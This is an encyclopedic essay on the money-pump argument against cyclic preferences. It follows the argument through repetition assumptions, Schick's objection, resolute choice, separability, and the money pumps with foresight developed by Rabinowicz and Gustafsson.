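# The assumption of endlessly repeated, unchanging choice in preference theory

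## The money-pump argument and what it assumes about repetition

Preference theory, a part of economics and philosophy, studies how an agent (usually a person, but possibly a household, firm or machine) ranks its options and what makes such a ranking reasonable. Most versions of the theory require that a ranking not be circular. In the money-pump argument, the most famous defence of this requirement, an agent with a circular ranking pays a small amount for each of a series of swaps, ends up with what it had at the start, and repeats the cycle until it has no money left.

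The money-pump story depends on an agent that gets the same offers repeatedly and always responds the same way. Real people remember what happened last time, anticipate what is coming, change their minds or leave. How much these differences matter depends on which features of the imaginary agent the argument needs.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that a preference always compares two things, which separates it from calling something good or wanting it. Preferences are transitive if an agent who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. They are cyclic if the agent ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

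*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses coffee to show how easily preferences can form a circle. Someone can have a cup with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and in those cases she prefers less sugar. So she ranks one lump above two, and two above three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she ranks three above one. If she cared only about limiting her sugar intake, she would rank one lump above three as well, and her preferences would be transitive.

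### The dean's three contracts

In the standard argument against such a ranking, the person who holds it pays for each trade. In Gustafsson's version, set in 1955, a university has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also arrange an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). The candidate thinks one step up in rank is worth giving up $500, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But the candidate doesn't think two steps are worth $1,000, and so prefers C to A. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract.

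| Trade | Candidate gives up | Candidate receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (full, $5,000) | C (assistant, $6,000) | $20 |
| 2 | C (assistant, $6,000) | B (associate, $5,500) | $40 |
| 3 | B (associate, $5,500) | A (full, $5,000) | $60 |

After three trades the candidate holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, even though each trade was an improvement by the candidate's own ranking. A money pump is a series of offers like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent paying for what it could have kept for free. If the dean keeps repeating the offers, a candidate with $600 in savings will have nothing left after ten cycles, or thirty trades.

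The ten cycles depend on the candidate paying $20 for every swap. Gustafsson argues that the candidate will pay something, because anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, for the pump to keep running, the next swap must always be worth some non-zero sum to the candidate, whatever trades came before. Even this condition is weaker than a constant $20. Suppose the candidate would pay $20 for the first swap, $10 for the second, $5 for the third, and half the previous amount each time after that. The dean could trade forever without collecting $40 in total. To lose all $600, the candidate must still be willing to pay $20 for the last swap, when only $20 remains.

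The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *a confusion about preference orderings* that if everything the agent cares about were the same after a full cycle of trades, the agent would have lost nothing. The pump does harm only because the agent also cares about money, which it does not get back. The candidate therefore never returns to the starting point. They begin with contract A and $600, have contract A and $540 after one cycle, and lose more with each further cycle. The choice between contracts repeats only if the candidate's ranking of them does not depend on how much money they have already lost.

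### From two bribes to an endless loop

The basic idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who argued in the 1920s that someone who violates certain rules of probability and preference would buy a bet that loses money whatever happens. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) introduced the job contracts and credits the example to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Its victim, Mr. S., has the same three jobs to choose from and the same circular ranking.

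Their first argument against Mr. S. is that his preferences leave him no rational choice among the jobs. They propose that a rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers no other, but whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another on the list. This argument involves no trading and needs only a single choice, so it would hold even if nobody ever offered him anything again.

The department head begins to deal only then. Mr. S. starts from the assistant post, pays $25 to become an associate professor, and pays another $25 to become a full professor. He is starting to walk away, well satisfied, when the department head calls him back, having just realized that Mr. S. would rather have the assistant post. The department head can arrange that too, "provided..." The scene ends there, when Mr. S. has paid $50 but has not yet completed one cycle.

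Later versions go much further. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stamp collector pays 10 cents a swap, and the dealer can go on "forever". Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a survey of the parallel arguments about betting, says the circle of trades "can be repeated indefinitely". Gustafsson's dean, with $60 in hand, is "only getting started". Not all of these writers rest their case on the endless version, and Gustafsson certainly does not, but it has become the usual way to present the argument. Yasgur (2007), in *money pump argument*, warns that it is easy to slide between the single circle and the version that runs until the money is gone, although the two may not justify the same conclusion.

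### Where repetition enters economics

The formal theory doesn't involve repetition. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman gives two axioms that nearly all mainstream economists start from. Completeness requires that, for any two options in some set, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity is the condition already described, extended to cover indifference. Both concern one ranking of one set of options, with no dates or order of events. Hausman lists the stability of preferences separately, among assumptions that economists mostly leave implicit. Stability means that preferences are known and fixed before anyone chooses, and rarely change. Hausman counts this among the assumptions on which experiments have cast the most doubt.

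Participants in online discussions of the money pump have also observed that the axioms behind expected utility do not represent sequences of choices. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the values of an option's possible outcomes, and its best-known axioms are those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. One reply to a forum question, *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, notes that in that framework "there are no decision trees and no history". A commenter on nostalgebraist's post went further and wrote that decision theory contains no time at all. Another correctly answered that sequences of choices are a large part of the subject, although the first commenter's claim is true of the axioms.

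Time matters as soon as someone tests whether a real person satisfies the axioms. Davidson and colleagues consider the objection to transitivity that a person can reasonably rank x above y and y above z today, and z above x tomorrow. They answer by dating the options. Today's x and tomorrow's x are different things, so the person ranks today's x above y, y above z, and z above tomorrow's x, which is not a circle. But nobody can make three choices at the same instant, so dating the options could turn any apparent circle into a series of consistent momentary rankings. They admit that if a preference were only a single choice, one could never establish how a person ranks more than two options.

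So they read a preference as a disposition that a person has over a period of time, with particular choices as evidence for it. Mr. S.'s three choices are then evidence that his ranking is circular, but they add that this conclusion would have to be reconsidered if he had changed his mind about the first and last jobs along the way. The paper that introduced the pump thus already contains the condition that preferences stay the same. They included it for the sake of measurement, because without it no one could say that Mr. S. has a circular ranking.

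Economists who test households for consistency depend on it in the same way. They infer a ranking from purchases. If a household bought one basket when it could have afforded another, it presumably liked the first at least as well. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, give a two-period example. In the first period the goods cost $1 and $2, and the consumer buys one unit of the first good and two of the second, for $5. In the second period the prices are swapped, and the consumer buys two units of the first good and one of the second, also for $5. In each period the other period's basket would have cost $4, so the consumer would have saved $2 by buying the same two baskets in the opposite order. A trader could have made the same $2 by buying the cheaper basket in each period and selling the consumer the more expensive one.

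This is a mistake only if the consumer wanted the same things in both periods. If the second good is ice cream and the first period is July, the consumer may simply have wanted more ice cream in hot weather. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum applied a test of this kind to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households and found that 396 of them violated consistency at some point. They also checked whether the violations were worse when they compared peak with off-peak seasons, and found no sign of it. Seasonal tastes are therefore an unlikely explanation, though the check cannot rule out every other change in what a household wanted over 104 weeks. They stress that their trader is fictional and serves only to put a dollar figure on each inconsistency. The test therefore doesn't require endless offers, or any offers, but it does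 assume that tastes stay the same between shopping trips.

Some defences of expected utility also appeal to repetition. Alongside proofs from axioms, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists long-run arguments, which Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* describes as treating each decision as one in a very long sequence. Unlike the money-pump argument, these arguments require neither an exploiter nor cyclic preferences.

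### Four assumptions in one

The repetition assumption consists of four assumptions that can fail separately, though critics object to them as a single assumption of endless, unchanging choice.

- Preferences stay fixed. Gustafsson states this openly: the agents in his decision problems do not revise their preferences along the way. It fails if the candidate, after paying two bribes, finds that academic titles have lost some of their charm.
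- The agent judges each offer alone. Gustafsson calls this myopic choice, which means judging each choice as if it were the only one the agent will ever make. It fails for anyone who remembers the last trade or can see the next one coming. The person who asked the forum question about memoryless agents put it in terms of pizza toppings: someone with circular tastes who knows that the waiter means to exploit them can just refuse the trade.
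- The agent must answer every offer. Saying no to a particular swap is an answer, and the dean can respond with another swap. What the assumption excludes is leaving the room. Hájek makes the corresponding point about bets: most people rightly believe that no cunning bookmaker is waiting for them, and someone who does see one coming can decline to deal at all.
- The offers never end. People die, deans retire, and savings of $600 last for thirty trades at $20.

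A defender of the argument can give up some of these assumptions and keep others. A pump that runs through only one cycle doesn't need endless offers, but the agent's preferences must still stay the same for three trades. Gustafsson also drops the assumption of myopic choice, and builds pumps of a few steps that work against agents with foresight. An objection to one assumption, such as the objection that nobody lives forever, therefore doesn't affect versions of the argument that don't rely on that assumption.

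### Fixed preferences, fixed choices, fixed policy

The claim that an agent "never changes" can mean that its preferences, its choices, or its policy stay fixed. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation it may meet. The money-pump story does not distinguish these meanings, because its victim is unchanging in every respect. In ordinary life, one of the three soon changes while another stays fixed.

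Hausman's shopper, Jill, likes bread best, then bananas, then apples. She takes a banana when the shop has run out of bread, and will take bread when it is back, without any change in her preferences. A change in knowledge can have the same effect, since someone may pass over what she likes best only because she wrongly believes it is not on offer. Hausman also mentions people who drink coffee at breakfast and beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. Their preferences need not have changed between morning and afternoon, because all day they rank coffee above beer for breakfast and beer above coffee for after mowing.

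Jill's policy is fixed too: take the highest item on the list that the shop has in stock. The pump's victim also follows a fixed policy: when holding A, pay for C; when holding C, pay for B; when holding B, pay for A. This policy takes into account only the contract in hand. If the situation also includes how much the candidate has already paid, the policy can have another rule: once $40 is gone, refuse everything. This candidate still ranks the three jobs in a circle and still follows one unchanging policy, but stops after two trades with the associate professorship. An unchanging policy therefore leads to endless losses only if it ignores the past, and whether it does depends on what the description of a situation includes. Suppose a candidate learns about the dean and starts refusing trades. The candidate may still be following the old policy if the description includes what the candidate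 has learned, but has adopted a new one if it includes only the contract in hand.

Preferences do not translate directly into moves either. Nostalgebraist imagines an agent in state A that would most like to be in state C but can get there only through B, which it likes less than A. An agent that can plan even a little will move to B first. An observer who took each move as a preference would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers B to A. Nostalgebraist notes that researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, routinely separate what is desirable (the reward function), which moves are possible, and what the agent actually does (the policy). Talk of agents that "follow their preferences" tends to blur these distinctions.

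Because of these gaps, a record of repeated payments is poor evidence of a circular ranking. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post describes someone who likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and who pays $1 every Saturday and every Monday to swap. This person spends $2 a week for life, but their preferences are fixed and not circular, and they get what they pay for. Changing preferences can also lead to repeated payments without a circular ranking. A candidate who prefers C to A on Monday, B to C on Tuesday and A to B on Wednesday may pay the dean exactly $60, even if their ranking was not circular on any of those days.

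### Whether one circle is enough

Nostalgebraist, though critical of the argument, grants that going around the cycle once is enough to make the point. Gustafsson's definition reflects the same idea. It requires a money-pump argument to show that, in some possible situation, an otherwise rational agent who knew in advance what choices it faced would pay for what it could have kept for free, so a loss of $60 is as sufficient as a loss of $600.

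If the loss is only a symptom of a fault in the ranking, then nine further circles increase the loss without strengthening the argument. They matter more if the pump is meant as a practical warning, because a person fond of their own tastes might accept losing $60 but would find it harder to accept ruin. But the practical warning also depends most on the assumption that the dean never tires and the candidate never learns.

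The commenter's shirt example shows how little repetition the other version needs. Suppose someone holds a ticket for a red shirt next Monday and, for that one day, prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. This person trades the red ticket for a yellow one, trades the yellow for a green one, and then pays $1 to trade the green for the original red. Every option is a shirt for the same Monday, so distinguishing the options by date doesn't remove the cycle. The three trades could take five minutes, during which the person's preferences must stay the same and the person must not think ahead.

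## Whether past trades may affect the next choice

The dean collects the third $20 only because the candidate answers the third offer as if the first two trades had never happened. In *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), the philosopher Frederic Schick argued that a circular ranking doesn't oblige anyone to ignore past trades. Someone who sees where the trades are leading can turn down the next one and still keep the ranking. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* quotes Schick's remark that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders".

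### From single trades to a series

Schick's objection concerns a step that the usual telling leaves out. With that step restored, the argument against the candidate has five parts:

1. The candidate ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.
2. So the candidate would pay something for each of the three trades, taken alone. Suppose the most they would pay is $30.
3. What they would pay for a trade does not depend on the trades they have already made.
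4. So they would pay up to $90 for all three trades in a row, the sum of the three separate amounts.
5. But the three trades together replace contract A with contract A, which is worth nothing to them.

Schick denies the third part, known as value-independence. Without it, the candidate can value each trade at $30 on its own and the whole series at zero. This is consistent because a trade made alone and the same trade at the end of a series are different things to buy.

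Ordinary choices often violate value-independence. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, gives the example of someone with $2 who needs to get home. The bus costs $1, and a cab, which they would prefer, costs $6. They would stake $1 on a die landing on six, for a prize of $6, because they could still take the bus if they lost. They would also take the same bet on five. But they wouldn't take both, because losing both would mean walking home.

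Armendt discusses this case because Schick raised the same objection to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Armendt replies, in part, that dollars are a poor measure of value here, because the walk home matters too. Armendt also argues that people who give extra weight to combined losses should hesitate to double the stake on a single bet, so they really disagree with the assumption that a person's odds are the same for small and large stakes. Armendt also considers a bettor who values the next bet differently after buying one, but treats this case as irrelevant because the laws of probability concern beliefs held at the same time.

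A defender of the money pump cannot easily dismiss the possibility that past trades affect the next choice, because the dean has to make the offers one after another. If he combined all three trades into one package, the candidate would see at once that it exchanged A for A.

### The three contracts with a memory

How well remembering past trades protects the candidate depends on what they compare. Suppose each move up the ranking is worth $30 to them, each move down costs them $30, and the dean still charges $20. A candidate who remembers the starting point can ask how each trade would change the overall result of the exchange so far.

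| Offer | Worth as the only trade | Whole exchange if accepted | Worth of the whole exchange | What the offer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give A, get C | $30 | A for C | $30 | $30 |
| Give C, get B | $30 | A for B | −$30 | −$60 |
| Give B, get A | $30 | A for A | $0 | $30 |
| Total | $90 | | | $0 |

This candidate pays $20 for the assistant professorship and stops there, because taking the associate professorship would turn a good exchange into a bad one. Their ranking is still circular, but they end up with C, which they rank above the A they started with, and they paid less for it than it was worth to them.

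A simpler memory works less well. Suppose the candidate only refuses to buy back what they have given up, and so values the last trade at zero. They pay $20 for C and $20 for B, then turn down A. The dean has not completed the cycle, so the candidate has not paid to get back something they could have kept for free. But they are $40 poorer and hold the associate professorship, which they rank below the full professorship they had at the start. By their own ranking, they would do better to pay the last $20 and return to A.

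Schick is right that a circular ranking doesn't commit anyone to paying for the whole series of trades. Whether the candidate ends up better off depends on where they stop, and a rule against completing the circle makes them stop one trade too late.

### The freedom to refuse

The candidate can decline every offer and keep contract A, but that freedom doesn't give them a reason to decline. A candidate who ranks C above A and considers nothing else wants the first trade. To turn it down, they need to consider something else, such as what has already happened, what is coming, or what the change would cost them.

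The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out that nobody can refuse a whole series of offers at the start. When the first offer arrives, the agent can accept or decline only that one, even if they can predict how they will answer the later ones. Levi was responding to a money pump in which the exploiter repeats any offer the agent turns down, which works even on agents who predict their later choices and take them into account. As Rabinowicz reports in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, Levi concluded that such agents are not irrational, because they never pass over a better option open to them at the time, and that their circular preferences only expose them to a kind of tax.

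Rabinowicz replies by changing the case to an agent who could settle the whole series at the start, but never thinks of doing so and decides on each offer as it comes. This agent does have a better option and still loses money. In Rabinowicz's view, all arguments of this type work only against people who decide piecemeal, so they show only that anyone who wants to be able to decide one thing at a time had better not have circular preferences. That is useful advice, since settling everything in advance takes a lot of effort and is often impossible, but it doesn't prove that a circular ranking is irrational in itself. Rabinowicz suspects that it is, but thinks the proof has to come from somewhere else.

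The cost of switching can also keep an agent in place, without any memory or plan. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, describes someone choosing between three apartments at the same rent:

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 40 m² | A garden | 5 minutes |
| Skyline | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| Brick wall | 100 m² | The wall next door | 30 minutes |

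The tenant prefers the skyline apartment to the garden one for its size and view, the brick-wall apartment to the skyline one for its size and commute, and the garden apartment to the brick-wall one for its view and commute. Before the tenant moves in, a rental agency can offer a series of swaps that leads back to the tenant's original choice, and charge $25 for the last swap. After the move, each swap also requires hiring a van and spending a weekend packing. If the preferred apartment isn't worth that trouble, the tenant stays.

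A defender of the money pump can accept all of this. The tenant now has to choose between staying in the garden apartment and living in the skyline apartment after a move, and prefers to stay. Their preferences among the available options are no longer circular, so the argument does not apply. High switching costs may explain why few people lose money this way, but they do not show that a circular ranking is reasonable when those costs are low.

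### Trades spread over twenty years

An agent can easily take past trades into account when one dean makes three offers in an afternoon, but this is much harder when the offers come over many years from people who have never met. The agent then needs a record of what they gave up long ago and has to notice that the latest offer is leading back to it.

An example from Rabinowicz can test how much memory this takes. An agent compares a hundred options in a hundred respects, and prefers one option to another if it is better in most of them. Rabinowicz arranges the options so that each one beats the one before it in 99 respects, and the first beats the last by the same margin. Suppose the agent starts with the first option and pays for five trades a year, returning to that option after twenty years.

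An agent who remembers only the last ten options will never notice anything wrong, because each new option is better than each of those ten in at least 90 of 100 respects. An agent who remembers every option will notice at the fifty-first trade, when the new option is for the first time worse than the one they started with. By then they have paid for fifty trades, and the option they hold is exactly as good as the one they had ten years earlier.

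Memory is therefore a weaker protection than the three-contract case suggests. But the example also does little to support the money-pump argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. A person who trades with strangers for twenty years does not know what offers will come. Their losses show that a circular ranking can be expensive for people with limited information, which is a practical reason to avoid one.

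A long series of trades also raises the question of whether one person is making all the decisions. Rabinowicz compares someone who makes such a series to a married couple with shared property. The wife ranks y first, x second and z third, while her husband ranks z above y. A trader charges the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife again to swap z for x. The couple ends up poorer with the x they started with, although neither has circular preferences and both may know exactly what is happening. Rabinowicz thinks that a person with little control over their later decisions is in a similar position. They would benefit from more coordination, but the lack of it does not make any single decision irrational.

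### Why a lost chance should count

The most important reply to Schick is that even if the candidate remembers every earlier trade, this need not affect their next choice. When the dean makes the third offer, the candidate can have A for a total of $60 or B for a total of $40, but can no longer have A for free. Since they prefer A to B by more than $20, they still have a reason to pay.

This reply relies on separability, the principle that only the options still available matter to a choice. By this principle, the $40 and the chance to keep A for free are both sunk costs. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that paying for something one can no longer have for free need not be irrational. Gustafsson places the fault in the ranking, not in the last payment. The same reply applies to the candidate who stopped at C. That candidate prefers B to C, but turned down B by comparing it with a free A that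 was no longer available.

Separability allows the past to affect the next choice. The past can change which options remain. Armendt's traveller, having lost $1, has only $1 left, so the next bet now risks a walk home. The past can also provide evidence, since the candidate may infer from two offers in a row what the dean intends. Someone can therefore reject value-independence and still accept separability.

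But a critic who does this has a limited defence. The dean can charge a cent for each trade, so that the candidate's savings hardly change. He can also announce all three offers at the start, so that the candidate learns nothing new between trades. If the candidate takes the first two trades and then refuses the third, the remaining explanation is that they once had A for free, and separability rules out that reason.

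The economist Mark Machina proposed a case in which a lost chance does seem to affect what someone should choose. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. The coin favours Abigail. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, seemingly because Benjamin has already had his chance.

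In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss and Abigail getting it without one are different outcomes, so the difference lies in what the mother can still bring about. The candidate might likewise say that getting A back after being fooled is a different outcome from simply having A. Gustafsson's test is whether it is rational to care about the difference. He thinks it is rational to care about fairness, but not about having been pumped, considered by itself.

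The candidate can count some of what they dislike about being pumped without violating separability. Thoma mentions the embarrassment of changing one's mind yet again. If going back to A would embarrass the candidate, that embarrassment still lies ahead and is part of what they are choosing. A defender can then describe a candidate who would feel no embarrassment and ask whether that person has any reason left to refuse.

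### Keeping to a plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen gave a different reason why the past should matter, which is that the agent has already made a decision. In resolute choice, the agent keeps to a plan they have adopted, even if they would now choose differently without it.

A resolute candidate first lists where each course of action would lead: A for nothing, C for $20, B for $40, or A for $60. They then pick one result and carry out each step that leads to it. Nobody would pick A for $60 when they could have A for nothing, so the dean can't money-pump this candidate.

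Choosing from the rest of the list is harder, because for each result on it, the candidate prefers some other result. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a rule that helps, which excludes a result only if another is better than both that result and everything that result beats. A for $60 beats only B for $40, and A for nothing beats them both, so the rule excludes A for $60 and permits the other three.

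The rule alone doesn't protect a candidate who applies it afresh at every offer. Such a candidate may set out to get B, end up with B and $40 less, and then look at the list of options again. A for nothing is no longer on the list, and A for $60 now looks better than staying with B. A resolute candidate who planned to stop at B stays there without reconsidering.

A resolute agent's plan still needs a goal. Rabinowicz calls a circle of preferences vicious if none of its options is worth choosing when all of them are available, and benign if at least one is. If the circle is vicious, the agent has no plan to adopt. McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that some option is always worth choosing. Davidson and colleagues believed that the circular ranking of their Mr. S. left him no rational choice, and anyone who believes this of circular rankings in general will think that McClennen assumes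 too much.

The first argument for resolute choice is that it has better results. Suppose two candidates have the same circular ranking and $600 each in savings. One plans to refuse every offer, does so, and ends the afternoon with contract A and $600. The other decides offer by offer and ends with contract A and $540. McClennen thought that looking ahead is enough to stop a money pump. But people who look ahead can still be exploited in other ways, and Rabinowicz reports that McClennen used this to argue that resoluteness is the better policy.

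McClennen also argued that the person who has to carry out the plan has a reason to do so. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* explains that, on this view, the earlier self partly controls the later one, and the later self has an incentive to honour the earlier decision when doing so produces the best result. The candidate facing the third offer is better off because they are someone who keeps their plans.

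Some critics object that a person who can choose a whole plan at the start faces a different problem from the candidate's, because they have an additional option. Rabinowicz rejects this objection because a resolute agent "is not a robot". They could abandon the plan at any offer, and each time they decide not to. Resoluteness is therefore a form of self-control, which most people have to some degree and which tends to be stronger over an afternoon than over twenty years.

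### Objections to resolute choice

*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six ways of being resolute and rejects them all as answers to the money pump. In one, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, which raises the separate question of whether preferences stay the same. In another, the agent keeps to a plan only when they don't prefer to abandon it. This doesn't help the candidate, who prefers to accept every offer.

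Some resolute agents would follow the plan against their own present preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because a preference is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. A candidate who still prefers to pay therefore has no reason to refuse. A defender of McClennen can reply that keeping the plan gives a better result than never having made it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to make the plan, but by the third offer the choice is between keeping the plan and abandoning it, and the candidate prefers to abandon it.

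This objection depends on the claim that rational people always act on their present preferences. It doesn't depend on separability, so it would apply equally to someone whose preferences took their entire past into account. Thoma has an argument that makes the claim about present preferences awkward for defenders of the pump.

Thoma asks why losing the money is bad. If the candidate's ranking of complete outcomes is the only standard, ending up with A minus $60 is bad because the candidate prefers A. But ending up with B is bad for the same reason, because the candidate prefers something else to every outcome, so nothing in the ranking sets the lost $60 apart. It is a real loss only because the candidate also wants money, as nostalgebraist observed, and Thoma treats that desire as more basic than the ranking.

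But if the ranking only summarises more basic desires, such as those for money, rank and salary, then acting on it at every step may not be the best way to satisfy them, and the candidate might do better by ignoring it at the crucial moment. Thoma concludes that the money pump gives a reason to avoid circular preferences only to people who also want their dispositions to choose to stay stable over time and across situations. This is a serious problem for the objection, because the pump works only if the loss is real and the candidate acts on the ranking that produced it.

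Other resolute agents would bind themselves, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Gustafsson objects that adopting a plan doesn't remove anyone's ability to abandon it, and that if the candidate does have a way to bind themselves, using it is an extra option that the original problem did not contain. A defender can add that option at a price. If a lawyer charges $100 to draw up a promise never to trade with the dean, the candidate is better off losing $60.

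Both points hold whether or not separability is true, since they concern what the candidate can do. Binding is still a good practical remedy when it is easy. But the money-pump argument requires only one possible situation in which the ranking leads to a loss, and a defender of the argument can always choose one where binding is hard.

The remaining possibility is that the candidate cares about the plan, or about not being pumped. If a preference is a ranking with everything considered, it already includes any wish to be steadfast, so we need not treat that wish as something separate that overrides the candidate's other preferences. It is simpler to say that the candidate prefers keeping B without having been pumped to getting A back by being pumped. Gustafsson puts Schick's objection in this group, because Schick's candidate cares about how they came to hold a contract as well as which contract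 it is.

Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care about either for its own sake. The reasons for adopting the plan may have disappeared, and having adopted it is not in itself a reason to continue. As for being pumped, the free A is a sunk cost by the third offer. Gustafsson acknowledges that this limits what people can rationally care about, and that a purely formal theory of decisions would have no such limit.

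### Whether a critic has to accept separability

Of these objections, only the one against caring about plans and lost chances depends on separability, and it comes close to restating separability. Saying that nobody should care about a lost chance for its own sake amounts to saying that only what can still be reached should matter. A critic who doubts separability will doubt this too, and may reply that they do care about lost chances, and that a theory of how to pursue one's goals should not prescribe the goals themselves.

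*Money-Pump Arguments* has a good answer to that reply. If an agent may count any difference between two outcomes, nobody is ever inconsistent, because one can always describe the options finely enough to make the circle disappear. A critic who wants any rules of consistency must accept that some differences don't count. But it doesn't follow that lost chances are among them. Critics and defenders could agree that some limit is necessary and still disagree about where it lies, and the dean's $60 does not settle that.

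Rabinowicz proposes a compromise called wise choice, in which whether separability holds depends partly on the agent. A wise chooser considers only the plans they expect to carry out. Someone who reliably keeps resolutions can plan to refuse the dean, and that resolution will influence their later choices. Someone who knows they will give in has to treat those later choices as beyond their control. Rabinowicz regards both people as rational, because the ability to keep a plan is desirable but not a requirement of rationality. On this view, a critic can reject separability as a general rule but can't guarantee that every rational person with circular preferences will refuse the dean.

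## Versions of the argument that need only a few choices

Few people keep to a plan as firmly as McClennen's resolute agent, but most can guess what they will do next. Suppose the dean announces all three offers before making the first, and the candidate makes no resolutions and treats past losses as sunk, but thinks ahead. The usual money pump fails against this candidate. Philosophers have since built others that succeed, most with no more than three offers, and these are the best test of whether the case against cyclic preferences needs repetition.

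### Looking ahead in the standard pump

Backward induction means predicting one's later choices and using those predictions to make the earlier ones. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) applies it to a version in which the agent pays only for the last trade, since one payment is enough to make the point. Here the dean likewise charges only for the last trade, the return to contract A, which costs $20. As before, each step up the ranking is worth $30 to the candidate. The table starts with the last offer because the candidate considers that offer first.

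| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Give B, get A for $20 | A, $20 poorer | B | Accept |
| 2. Give C, get B | A, $20 poorer, through offer 3 | C | Refuse |
| 1. Give A, get C | C, because they will refuse offer 2 | A | Accept |

The candidate takes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps the assistant professorship, which they prefer to the contract they started with. They have not paid for anything they already had. The candidate who remembered the starting point also stopped at C, but only by comparing B with a free A that was no longer on offer. The candidate with foresight stops there without violating separability, because they refuse B only for what it would lead to.

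Rabinowicz proves that this defence works however many options the circle contains and however many times the exploiter plans to go round it. A far-sighted agent knows what they will end up with if they accept the first offer, and accepts only if they prefer that to what they have. They may make some trades, but they always stop before completing the first circle.

### A dean who repeats his offers

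In the autumn of 1997, Rabinowicz found a money pump that works even on someone with foresight. In the standard version, the dean gives up as soon as the candidate refuses an offer. In Rabinowicz's version, the dean makes a refused offer again at the next stage, so what the candidate has after the three stages depends only on how many times they accept.

| Offers accepted | Final result |
|---|---|
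| None | A |
| One | C |
| Two | B |
| Three | A, $20 poorer |

The candidate prefers each result to the one above it, although the last is plainly worse than the first. They will therefore accept whatever the dean offers at the third stage. Knowing this at the second stage, they see that accepting leads to one more acceptance in total than refusing, so they accept there too. At the first stage, the choice is between three acceptances and two, which means between A for $20 and B. They accept, and so pay $20 for a contract they could have kept by refusing all three offers.

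The same reasoning works for any number of stages, as long as the fee never outweighs a step up the ranking. Knowing the whole scheme in advance doesn't help the candidate, because the offers now continue even after a refusal.

### Trusting oneself after a mistake

This pump depends on a questionable requirement of backward induction, that the candidate predict their choices at every point in the problem, including points they could reach only by choosing badly. If accepting the first offer is the rational choice, a candidate who refuses it has made a mistake and has less reason to expect good choices afterwards. Mistakes might also become a habit, which would make the candidate's later choices worse.

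*Money-Pump Arguments* gives a set of predictions that would break the pump. Suppose the candidate expects that if they accept the first offer, they will wrongly refuse the other two and be left with C, but that if they refuse it, they will accept the other two and get B. They prefer B to C, so they refuse the first offer. Accepting it would therefore be a mistake, so the candidate has predicted bad choices only after a bad choice. The predictions are consistent, and the dean gets no money.

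Rabinowicz suggested that in such a short problem the agent could dismiss an earlier mistake as isolated. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that this does not work for agents who had little confidence in themselves to begin with. And a candidate who has refused twice would have to dismiss two mistakes in a row as isolated.

### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the difficulty by reversing the order of the offers and ending the dealing once the candidate accepts one. The candidate again holds A. The dean first offers to go away for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B. If the candidate refuses that too, the dean offers to swap A for C. A candidate who refuses all three offers keeps A and pays nothing.

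| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Give A, get C | C | A | Accept |
| 2. Give A, get B | B | C, through offer 3 | Accept |
| 1. Pay $20, keep A | A, $20 poorer | B, through offer 2 | Accept |

The candidate pays the $20 at once to avoid their own next choice. They know that if the conversation continued, they would swap A for B, and they prefer A to B by more than $20. The dean never makes the other two offers.

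At every offer in this upfront pump, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the problem. The candidate therefore never has to predict what they would do after a mistake. It is enough that they choose rationally, and trust themselves to do so, as long as they have not yet made one. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz prove this by contradiction:

1. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. The candidate then reaches the second offer without a mistake, and still trusts themselves.
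2. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational as well. The candidate would then reach the third without a mistake and take C. But they can foresee this at the second offer, and they prefer B to C, so refusing the second offer is not rational after all.
3. The candidate would therefore take B at the second offer. They can foresee this at the first, and they prefer A for $20 to B. So refusing the first offer is not rational either, which contradicts the first step.

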